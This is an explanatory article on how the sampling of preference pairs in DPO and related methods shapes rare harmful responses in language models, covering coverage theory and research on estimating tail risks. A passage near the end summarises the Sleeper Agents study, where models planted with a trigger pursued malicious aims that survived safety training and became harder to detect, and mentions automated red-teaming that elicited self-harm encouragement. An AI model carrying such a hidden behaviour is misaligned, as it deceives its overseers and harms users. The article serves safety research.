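# How the sampling of preference pairs affects rare harmful behaviour in language models

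## Preference pairs and the distributions they are drawn from

Preference optimisation is a method for adjusting a language model after its initial training. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, have a person or another model mark the better response in each pair, and change the original model's parameters so that it produces the better kind more often. They use the method both to make models more helpful and to make them refuse requests for dangerous help.

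A preference pair carries information about the two responses in it. If a model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, and the developers build their pairs from a few attempts per prompt, that answer may not appear in any pair. The source of the pairs can therefore affect what the model learns, but according to the basic theory, it does so only because real training falls short of ideal conditions. Under ideal conditions, the source makes no difference to where training ends.

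### Policies, and a toy example

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token with some probability. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response y to the prompt x, written π(y|x). The model, seen as a distribution over responses, is called a *policy*. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before preference training, which developers have usually already fine-tuned on examples of good responses.

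In a simplified example, a prompt asks for help with something dangerous and only three responses are possible: a refusal A, a vague answer B and a harmful answer C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001. C is a *rare harmful response*, meaning a harmful response to which the current model gives a low but non-zero probability. A real model has an enormous number of possible responses, many of them nearly identical. Three responses are enough to show the arithmetic, but they cannot show how training on one wording affects similar wordings.

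### What preference training aims at

Theorists usually assume that each response has a true reward r(x,y), a number for how good it is, and that labels depend on rewards through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

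If the refusal (A) has a reward of 1, the vague answer (B) 0.5 and the harmful answer (C) 0, labellers prefer A to C in 73% of comparisons, and A to B, or B to C, in 62%. The labels are noisy, since labellers prefer the harmful answer to the refusal in the other 27% of comparisons. The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these percentages.

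Training does not simply maximise the reward, because a policy that chases reward without limit can lose its variety and drift into responses that the reward was never fitted to judge. A penalty holds it near the reference policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. Theorists call it the reverse KL when the trained policy comes first, as here. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out a practical consequence of that order: the average runs over the trained policy's own responses, so measuring the penalty takes fresh samples from that policy. The full objective for one prompt is

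J(π) = (average of r(x,y) over y from π) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Its maximum has a closed form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into J gives J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The KL divergence is never negative and is zero when π = π*, so π* maximises J.

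With β = 0.5 the toy example comes out as follows. The last column holds β log(π*/π_ref), a quantity that becomes important below.

| Response | π_ref | Reward r | Optimum π* | β log(π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, refusal | 0.900 | 1 | 0.961 | 0.033 |
| B, vague answer | 0.099 | 0.5 | 0.039 | −0.467 |
| C, harmful answer | 0.001 | 0 | 0.00014 | −0.967 |

Perfect training therefore leaves C possible. Its probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 6,900, so a service that received this prompt a million times would still give the harmful answer about 145 times. Lowering β to 0.1 reduces the probability of C to roughly 1 in 20 million. But the exponential is never zero, so no positive β completely removes a response that the reference policy can produce.

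The probability of C also has little effect on the objective. At the optimum, J equals 0.967. A policy that got the ratio of A to B right but left the probability of C at its original 0.001 would score only about 0.0005 less. A policy that always refused would score 0.947, slightly less than the untrained reference policy's 0.950, because the extra penalty outweighs the extra reward. An average over responses gives a rare response very little weight, however bad it is, unless its reward is extremely low.

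### Direct preference optimisation

The older route to π* has two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the labelled pairs, and then use reinforcement learning to push the policy towards responses which that model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do both at once. Solving the closed form for the reward gives

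r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The trouble with this expression is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a real model. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, however, and both contain the same Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone. For a pair with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is

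−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

averaged over the pairs.

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the *implicit reward*. DPO fits it to the true reward as a reward model would, up to a constant for each prompt. In the table, this constant is 0.967, so the last column is the reward column minus 0.967. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward function matches some policy's implicit reward up to such a constant, so expressing the reward this way loses no generality.

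During training, implicit-reward differences do not exactly match true reward differences. The *implicit-reward error* δ for two responses is their true reward difference minus their implicit-reward difference. A policy that starts as a copy of π_ref initially gives every response an implicit reward of zero, so in the toy example δ starts at 1 for the pair A and C and at 0.5 for the other two pairs.

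A gradient step on one pair raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is large if the rejected response has the higher implicit reward, and shrinks towards zero as the preferred response's lead grows. The probabilities of other responses change only indirectly, because all probabilities must sum to one and because responses in a real model share parameters.

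### Offline, on-policy and iterative sampling

The DPO loss is an average over pairs, and the distribution behind that average is the *sampler*. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, define it as a pair of distributions, π^s1 for one response and π^s2 for the other. The weight of two responses y and y′ in the loss is then

π^s(y,y′) = π^s1(y) π^s2(y′) + π^s1(y′) π^s2(y),

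which counts both orders in which they could arise. Either distribution may change as the model trains, but the gradient treats the weights as fixed numbers, so training never lowers the loss by altering which pairs it draws. Having two distributions rather than one makes room for deliberate contrasts, such as a response from the current model against one from an older model.

In *offline sampling*, developers draw the pairs once from a fixed source and label them before training begins. Rafailov and colleagues described DPO this way, with both responses in each pair drawn from the reference policy, π_ref. They also expected people to reuse public datasets, whose source model may be unavailable. In that case, they advised first fitting π_ref to the preferred responses so that it at least resembles the model that wrote them.

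Offline pairs remain in use. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026), which trains models to reframe how people explain events in their lives, samples a set of candidates from base models, scores each one with another language model, and keeps the highest and the lowest if their scores differ by at least 0.5. Because the last step chooses the two responses jointly, two independent distributions can describe the candidates but not the pairs that are kept.

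*On-policy sampling* draws both responses from the current version of the model being trained. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) brought it to DPO without a separate reward model in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. At every training step, their procedure draws two responses from the current policy, asks a larger language model which is better, and applies the ordinary DPO update. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the online loss as the offline loss with pairs drawn from the current model instead of the stored dataset.

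Guo and colleagues distinguish two gaps that on-policy sampling closes. A stored dataset may come from another model, in which case it doesn't match the policy even at the start of training. Even if the dataset came from the starting model, a mismatch develops during training because each update changes the policy but not the pairs.

*Iterative sampling* lies between the two. Training proceeds in rounds, each with a fresh batch of pairs. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) analysed this scheme for the KL-penalised objective in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. Each of their rounds starts by choosing two policies based on all the data so far. The first is the best current guess at π*. The second is chosen to make the comparisons informative. It may be the reference policy, or a policy picked because its responses differ from the first one's in ways the data have not yet settled.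 The KL penalty always uses the original model as its reference.

Credit for iteration is harder to assign than credit for the other two. Guo and colleagues attribute a method named Iterative DPO to Xu and colleagues in 2023. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge two concurrent variants, one of which replaces the reference policy with the latest model after each round, and note that AI companies were already collecting new human comparisons every week. Their own contribution was mainly the theory and the practical algorithms that follow from it.

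### Why the sampler should make no difference

Suppose that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that the policy is unrestricted (it can take any set of probabilities), and that the sampler gives every pair of distinct responses some positive weight w. Let h stand for the implicit-reward difference between two responses y and y′, and let p = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) be the probability that a labeller prefers y. With unlimited data, each pair contributes to the loss

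w × [ −p log σ(h) − (1 − p) log σ(−h) ].

The bracket has a single minimum, at σ(h) = p, where h equals the true reward difference and δ is zero. The policy π* reaches this minimum for all pairs at once, because its implicit reward is the true reward minus a constant. Multiplying the brackets by different positive weights therefore cannot move the minimum.

Nor can another policy tie with it. The implicit-reward differences fix the ratio between any two responses' probabilities, and those ratios, with the requirement that everything sums to one, fix the policy. A different policy must therefore get at least one pair wrong, and that pair has positive weight. (The condition on pairs is stronger than necessary. Comparisons of A with B and of B with C would settle the difference between A and C.)

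By this argument, a sampler that produces C once in a thousand draws and one that produces it in half its draws lead to the same 0.00014. In practice, on-policy and offline training have given different results. Guo and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with each kind of DPO and had human raters compare the two models on prompts that test for harmlessness. The raters preferred the on-policy model in 60% of cases and the offline model in 4%, and rated the rest as ties. The offline model learned from human labels and the on-policy model from a larger model's labels, so the difference in labellers may explain part of the gap.

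### Four ways in which the sampler still matters

The assumptions about preferences and policies can fail. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that the optimum is the same under every sampler only if preferences are exactly Bradley–Terry. A real network is also restricted, because its responses share parameters. If it cannot bring δ to zero for every pair, training produces a compromise that gives more weight to frequent pairs. Errors about C therefore add little to the training loss when the sampler seldom produces C.

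The speed of training also matters, because developers stop long before the policy reaches an exact optimum. In the unrestricted policy that Shi and colleagues study, every response has its own parameter, and the gradient on that parameter is a sum over the pairs containing the response, each multiplied by its weight under the sampler. At a given learning rate, the parameter for a response in few pairs therefore changes slowly. Two samplers that lead to the same optimum can have quite different effects on C after the same number of steps, and Shi and colleagues show that the choice of sampler can change the rate at which δ shrinks.

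If the sampler never draws C, the proof fails because the loss then depends only on the ratio of A to B, which at the optimum is about 25 to 1. A policy with probabilities of 0.48, 0.02 and 0.50 for A, B and C also has that ratio, so it achieves the same minimal loss as π* while giving the harmful answer half the time. Whether training would reach such a policy depends on its starting point and on the shared parameters. Song and colleagues formalise this as a condition on how well the pairs must cover the possible responses.

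Finally, the proof averages over the labels that labellers would give to each pair in the long run, but a real dataset holds a finite number of them. If C appears in a single pair, opposite the refusal, there is a 27% chance that the label favours C, and training on that pair will then raise the probability of the harmful answer relative to the refusal. Even a correct label doesn't measure the size of the true difference, so with only one label to fit, the loss keeps falling as the implicit rewards of the two responses move apart without limit. The proof also requires only that a response have positive probability under the sampler, and such a response can still be missing from every pair that the developers collect.

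## How often a rare harmful response enters the training pairs

A harmful response can be missing from the training pairs because the model seldom writes it, or because the pairs leave out the prompts that provoke it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate axes of safety evaluation, one covering the outputs a model can give to a single input and the other covering the inputs it receives. They observe that most existing evaluations explore the inputs and draw only one or a few outputs for each.

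The overall rate of harm is the sum, over all prompts x, of ρ(x) times the probability of a harmful response to x, where ρ(x) is the share of queries that consist of x. A rate of one in a million could mean that every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, or that a single prompt, which makes up one in a million queries, produces it every time. Either way, a billion queries would produce about 1,000 harmful responses. But if the risk is spread evenly, sampling any prompt enough times will eventually produce a harmful response. If only one prompt carries the risk, resampling the others will never reveal it, but a single response to that prompt will.

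Harmful behaviour is easier to reveal than to correct. When a policy answers a prompt harmfully every time, both responses in an on-policy pair are harmful, and the label can only mark which is less bad. If the probability of a harmful response is p, a pair contains one harmful and one harmless response with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1.

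### Counting in 10,000 pairs

Suppose developers draw 10,000 on-policy pairs, or 20,000 responses, for the prompt in the toy example, before training has changed the model much. If the harmful answer C has probability p, a pair contains C with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which is close to 2p when p is small. The probability that no pair contains C is (1 − p)^20,000, or roughly e^(−20,000p).

| Probability of C | Expected pairs containing C | Chance that no pair contains C | Expected number in a billion responses |
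|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 2 in a billion | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 98% | 1,000 |

For a 95% chance of seeing C at least once, developers need about 1.5/p pairs, or 150,000 pairs when p is 1 in 100,000. Language models receive far more queries than this in deployment. Angell and colleagues estimate billions a day, although only some ask for dangerous help.

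Labellers can still choose the wrong response when C appears in a pair. Of the 20 pairs in the top row, about 18 compare C with the refusal A and 2 compare it with the vague answer B. With the toy example's noisy labellers, five or six of the 20 labels would favour C. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, labels against C would outnumber labels for it in only about 59% of datasets of this size. Labellers who saw a wider gap between the refusal and the harmful response would make fewer mistakes, but the number of pairs containing C would stay the same.

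The table also assumes that all 10,000 pairs use the same prompt, which makes C more likely to appear. If only 1% of the pairs use prompts that can lead to C, those 100 pairs contain only 200 sampled responses, and even a response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is absent from the whole dataset 82% of the time.

### The push on a rarely drawn response

When C does appear, it receives little of the training signal. In the setting of Shi and colleagues, where each response has its own parameter, the expected change in the parameter for response y in one step is proportional to

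Σ_{y′} π^s(y,y′) [σ(r(y) − r(y′)) − σ(h(y,y′))],

where π^s(y,y′) is again the pair's weight under the sampler and h its implicit-reward difference. The sum runs over the partners y′ that y could meet in a pair. The bracket is the gap between how often labellers prefer y to that partner and how often the current implicit rewards predict that they will.

At the start of training every implicit reward is zero, so the predicted preference is 50% for every pair. Labellers prefer C to A 27% of the time, which makes the bracket 0.27 − 0.5 = −0.23, and an on-policy sampler gives that pair a weight of 2 × 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0018. The pair of C and B adds very little, and the total push on C is −0.00044. The push on B is −0.022, about 50 times as strong, even though B is a better response than C. A sampler that chose uniformly among the three responses would make the push on C −0.079, about 180 times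 the on-policy figure.

The probability of C still falls, because the rising parameter for A leaves less probability for the other responses. If the pairs keep coming from the reference policy, C has a probability of about 1 in 1,600 when the error between A and B has shrunk to 5% of its starting value, compared with 1 in 6,900 at the optimum. The remaining error for C then shrinks more than a hundred times more slowly than the error between A and B did. Sampling from the current policy doesn't solve this, because fewer pairs contain C as its probability falls. In a real network, pairs without C can also raise or lower its probability, because responses share parameters.

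The weakness extends beyond DPO. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes it as a general problem with training for average performance, which can fail to control the probability of rare but very harmful events.

### How small the probabilities are in real models

Angell and colleagues looked for rare harmful responses in five open-weight models already trained for safety. They sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get round refusals). A language model scored every response from 0 to 1, and they counted responses scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. For comparison, they generated one response by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step.

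| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would produce at least one false positive for 63% of requests. But the same judge scored all five models, and it flagged at least one response for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo. Unless its error rate varies widely between models, false positives cannot explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

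If developers spread 10,000 preference pairs evenly over these 313 requests, they would draw about 64 responses to each. For a request that the model answers harmfully 1 time in 1,000, there is about a 94% chance that none of those 64 responses would be harmful.

Drawing 10,000 responses per prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also use *importance sampling*. They sample from an altered version of the model, called the proposal, that gives harmful responses more often. They then weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. The average weight, counting harmless responses as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original rate. In the toy example, a proposal that produced C half the time would give each C a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. A hundred draws would then estimate the rate of 0.001 with a standard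 error of 10% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 draws for the same precision.

Real savings are smaller, because a proposal that gives harmful answers may not word them as the original model would. Angell and colleagues build their proposal by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that shifts it away from refusing. They then bring it closer to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities, or by returning to the original model after the first few tokens. Their estimates match those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and they can measure a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

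Below that level, there is little to check the method against. Even ten harmful responses in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The reported probability for one request to Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, extrapolate from a less safe model to a safer one. They combine Qwen 3 4B with a copy that lacks its tendency to refuse, sampling each token from a weighted sum of the two models' logits (log-probabilities before normalisation). As the original model's weight increases, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in roughly a straight line. They extend this line to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

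Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to distinguish requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it would never answer. The method was as accurate as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many responses, and more accurate than importance sampling. But the test only measured ranking, and a method can rank requests well while getting their probabilities wrong. The straight line is also only an empirical regularity, as Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge. A commenter on their post noted that it might mislead if the original model's most common insult is one the altered copy never uses. Mixing in the copy would then make only the copy's own most common insult more common, and the extrapolation would miss the original model's more frequent one.

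### Forecasting the worst prompt

The estimates so far concern prompts that the researchers already have. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) test a set of prompts and forecast the highest *elicitation probability* in a much larger set of n prompts. They define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled response to it shows a given behaviour.

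Jones and colleagues' method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. It assumes that among the most dangerous prompts, the quantity −log(−log p), where p is a prompt's elicitation probability, has the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard forms for extremes. Under this assumption, −log p for the top prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the top prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top prompt in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, so the forecast for the top prompt in 10,000 is 10^(−2.67), or about 1 in 460. They fit the relationship to the ten highest values in the test set.

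For their main experiment, they chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned only to be helpful write 100,000 prompts about each. They then measured the probability that a model would give one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, which they could compute without sampling. They used tests on 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

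The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the tested prompts, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

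Checking for one fixed sentence misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and the test prompts always came from the same source as those used for the forecasts. Real users may ask different questions, and attackers may adapt theirs to the model.

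### Prompts that the training set leaves out

Small changes in wording can make a prompt far more likely to produce a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million. When a paraphrase asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances, the probability was 28%. Pairs built only from the original wording would almost certainly contain no harmful response, so developers might reasonably conclude that there was nothing to correct.

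Hubinger and colleagues deliberately created an extreme version of this problem in *Sleeper Agents*. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), they trained models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and then to pursue malicious aims. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training meant to remove it. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so the behaviour remained but was harder to find. Sampling explains at least part of this persistence, because safety training on prompts without the trigger produces almost no malicious responses to penalise.

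The main reason this result may not apply more widely is that the researchers planted the behaviour. Deliberate training can teach a network to distinguish sharply between prompts with and without the trigger. A harmful tendency that arises by accident may not be confined so sharply to certain prompts, so correcting it on common prompts could also correct it on rare ones. The experiments show that safety training can leave a triggered behaviour in place, but they do not measure how often ordinary training produces one.

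Separate evidence suggests that unusual prompts can bring out harmful behaviour that nobody planted. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page about partner organisations, describes a search by Transluce, a non-profit research lab. Transluce used reinforcement learning to train agents that write realistic prompts to elicit a chosen behaviour from open-weight models, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. It guided the search with a *propensity bound*, a lower bound on how often, and how strongly, a model's responses fit a description in ordinary language. The agents found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. A high bound means that a behaviour is common for a given prompt, but the behaviour may also be common when the bound is low.

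Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) at Transluce have since extended this kind of search in *WeirdChat*, which catalogues more than 1,300 unexpected behavioural patterns that they elicited automatically. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, look for categories of user query that make a model violate its specification, because a category is more likely than a single odd string to turn up in real use.

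Finding a dangerous prompt doesn't show how often people will send it, as a Transluce speaker acknowledges in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. To calculate that frequency, researchers need a probability distribution over prompts. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) follow a set-up by Wu and Hilton, specifying such a distribution and removing all randomness from the output. They estimate how often a random input makes a small transformer choose a particular next token, at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

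When a harmful response is this rare, importance sampling over input text often finds no input that produces it, and so estimates its probability as zero. Parulekar and Liu instead break the rare event into stages, each fairly likely once the previous one has occurred, and multiply the stage probabilities. For example, six stages with a probability of one tenth each give an overall probability of one in a million. They search the network's internal activations instead of input text. Their method often does best when overestimates and underestimates are penalised equally. When underestimates are penalised much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate can do better.

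Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply a similar staged method to models they can only query from outside, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With as few as 200 queries, they estimate how often prompts cause responses that are far too long. A formula generates their prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, which makes the prompt distribution exact and repeatable but unlike what people type. They therefore present their probabilities as a standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

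## Coverage and what it guarantees

Training pairs contain little information about rare responses, and coverage theory connects that shortage to the quality of the trained policy. Its basic quantity is the *density ratio* π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where π is a policy of interest and μ is the distribution the training responses were sampled from. If the ratio is 50, π gives response y to prompt x 50 times as often as μ does, so a mistake about that response counts 50 times as much under π as it did in training.

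### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues take μ to be the reference policy and define two conditions on the ratio. *Global coverage* holds with constant C_glo if π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is at most C_glo for every prompt x, every response y and every policy π. Since π can be a policy that gives y with probability 1, C_glo must be at least 1/π_ref(y|x) for every possible response. In the toy example, the refusal A requires a constant of 1.1, the vague answer B requires about 10, and the harmful answer C requires 1,000.

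For real models, the coverage constant is extremely large. Even a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half under the reference policy, requires a constant of about 10³⁰. If the reference policy can't produce some response at all, no finite constant is large enough.

*Local coverage* imposes the same limit on the ratio, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy, averaged over prompts, is at most ε_kl. The local constant is never larger than the global one, and Song and colleagues note that it is always finite. It can still be very large, because the ratio at a response y can reach roughly exp(ε_kl/π(y|x)).

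Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful response once in a million attempts, and a trained policy gives it 1% of the time while keeping all other responses in their old proportions. The KL divergence between them is

0.01 log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

Suppose a policy gives a harmful response with probability 0.01, and the reference model gives it with probability one in a million. The density ratio for that response is 10,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give). The divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the policy's responses, so the harmful response contributes 9.2 × 0.01, and the other responses lower the total slightly. With β = 0.5, the penalty for making the harmful response 10,000 times as likely is about 0.04.

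Averaging KL divergence over prompts makes large changes on a few prompts even harder to detect. If the policy always gives the harmful response to one prompt in a thousand and is unchanged on the rest, its divergence is 13.8 nats on that prompt but 0.014 nats on average. A small KL divergence is therefore poor evidence that rare harmful responses have stayed rare.

### How DPO can fail without limit

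Guarantees for DPO assume that its implicit reward is accurate to some degree. Song and colleagues assume that the squared difference between the implicit reward and the true reward, averaged over responses from the reference policy, is at most ε. This assumption favours DPO because it requires even the constant for each prompt to be right, but it still bounds only the average error. The common claim that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning requires the implicit reward to be right for every response, which Song and colleagues consider unrealistic for anything learned from data.

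Average accuracy is not enough when the reference policy never produces some response. Song and colleagues prove this with three responses, of which the reference policy produces only two. In the toy example, suppose the reference policy never gives C, and another policy's implicit rewards for A and B are both too low by √ε. The average squared error is exactly ε, so the premise holds. But the probabilities of A and B are each exp(−√ε/β) times what they should be, so they add up to less than one, and C gets the remainder. With β = 0.5, C gets 18% when ε = 0.01 and still gets 2% when ε = 0.0001.

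The KL divergence is infinite if a policy puts any positive probability on a response that the reference policy never gives, so the objective J for this policy is minus infinity. Earlier counterexamples assumed unlimited reward errors or labellers who never disagree, but this one holds even with small errors, noisy labels and rewards within a fixed range. Song and colleagues find the same failure in identity preference optimisation (IPO), a related offline method.

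The infinity comes from the penalty and would appear even if C were the best response of the three. Language models normally give every string of tokens positive probability, so in practice the penalty would be large but finite. The proof also shows only that such a policy satisfies the accuracy premise, not that training would produce it.

### What global coverage buys

Song and colleagues prove that, when global coverage holds, DPO falls short of the optimum by an amount of order C_glo√ε. Their short proof shows where the constant comes from.

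A policy trained by DPO is the best possible policy for its own implicit reward, just as π* is for the true reward. Comparing the two gives

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) ≤ average of δ(y₁,y₂), with y₁ drawn from π* and y₂ from π_DPO,

where δ is the implicit-reward error for the pair. An average is never larger than the root of the mean square, so it is enough to limit the mean of δ². Training has limited it only for pairs drawn from the reference policy. Replacing π_ref by π* for one response multiplies the mean by at most C_glo, and replacing it by π_DPO for the other does so again. The square root of C_glo² is C_glo, and what remains is of order √ε.

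In the toy example, the bound is too weak to be useful. With ε = 0.01 and the constant factor left out, the bound is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, while the rewards differ by at most 1. For the bound to fall to 0.1, ε would have to be one hundred-millionth.

The actual damage is smaller than 100 but still serious. Suppose the implicit rewards are right for A and B, and all the error falls on C. Since C makes up a thousandth of the draws, a squared error of 10 on C adds only 0.01 to the average, so its implicit reward can be too high by √10, or about 3.2. Multiplying C's reference probability by exp(3.2/0.5) and renormalising gives it a probability of 7.5%, compared with 0.014% at the optimum. The policy loses about 0.2 on the objective.

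This gets worse as C gets rarer. If C has probability p under the reference policy and the average squared error is ε, the error on C can be as large as √(ε/p), and the policy depends exponentially on that error. The table keeps ε at 0.01 and β at 0.5.

| Probability of C under π_ref | Largest error on C | C at the optimum | C with that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.014% | 7.5% |
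| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.0014% | 99.99% |

Song and colleagues use the same effect in a proof. They give a response a probability of 1/n⁴ and an error of n, so the average squared error is 1/n². As n grows, this average approaches zero while the trained policy moves arbitrarily far from the reference policy. The last row of the table shows their construction with n = 10.

These are the largest errors that the average permits, and ordinary training may do much better. With 10,000 pairs from the reference policy, about 20 would contain C, and their labels would be enough to estimate its reward with a standard error of about 0.5. An error of that size multiplies the probability of C by about 2.7, which leaves it near 0.04%. But this estimate relies on those 20 labels, and it becomes less accurate as C becomes rarer. Xiong and colleagues studied what DPO needs to converge to π* even with unlimited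 data. They thought it hard to expect any dataset fixed in advance to provide enough coverage for the strongest models.

### Online reinforcement learning with bounded rewards

Song and colleagues compare DPO with the older two-stage method, whose reward model learns from the same offline pairs with the same average accuracy. The two methods differ in where they measure the policy's distance from the reference model. The older method's KL penalty uses new responses sampled from the policy, while DPO uses only the responses in its dataset.

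The guarantee for this method also assumes that the reward model's outputs stay between −R′ and R′. This is realistic, because developers commonly clip or normalise rewards. The assumption doesn't carry over to DPO, because its implicit reward is a log-ratio of probabilities, which has no natural limit. Bounded rewards keep the KL divergence of the trained policy below 2R′/β, so the local constant for that distance can replace C_glo. The shortfall is then of order C_local√ε.

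This can be a large improvement. If the reference policy can never produce some response, the local constant still gives a finite bound, while the global constant gives none. But the gain may be slight for rare responses that the reference policy can produce. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.5, the limit is 4 nats. A policy within 4 nats of the toy reference policy can give C up to about 67% of the time, so the local constant is about 670, compared with a global constant of 1,000. With β = 0.05, the limit is 40 nats. No policy over the three responses is more than 6.9 nats from the reference, so the two constants are equal.

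Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that bounded rewards protect the policy more directly. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each response between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times its reference probability. At β = 0.5 these factors are 0.14 and 7.4, so C must end up between 0.014% and 0.74%, whatever mistakes the reward model makes. The upper limit is about a tenth of the 7.5% that an unbounded error on C could produce. At β = 0.1 the upper factor is about 22,000, which places no upper limit on C.

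### HyPO

Song and colleagues also proved that DPO would have the online method's guarantee if it could exclude every policy more than 2R′/β from the reference. Those policies can't be removed directly from the ones a network can represent, so they approximated the restriction with a penalty, in a method called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of offline pairs and samples new responses from the current policy to estimate its KL divergence from the reference. It adds this estimate to the loss with a small weight. HyPO needs no labels for the new responses and no separate reward model.

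They tested HyPO in 2024 on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, with GPT-4 as judge and three training runs for each method.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

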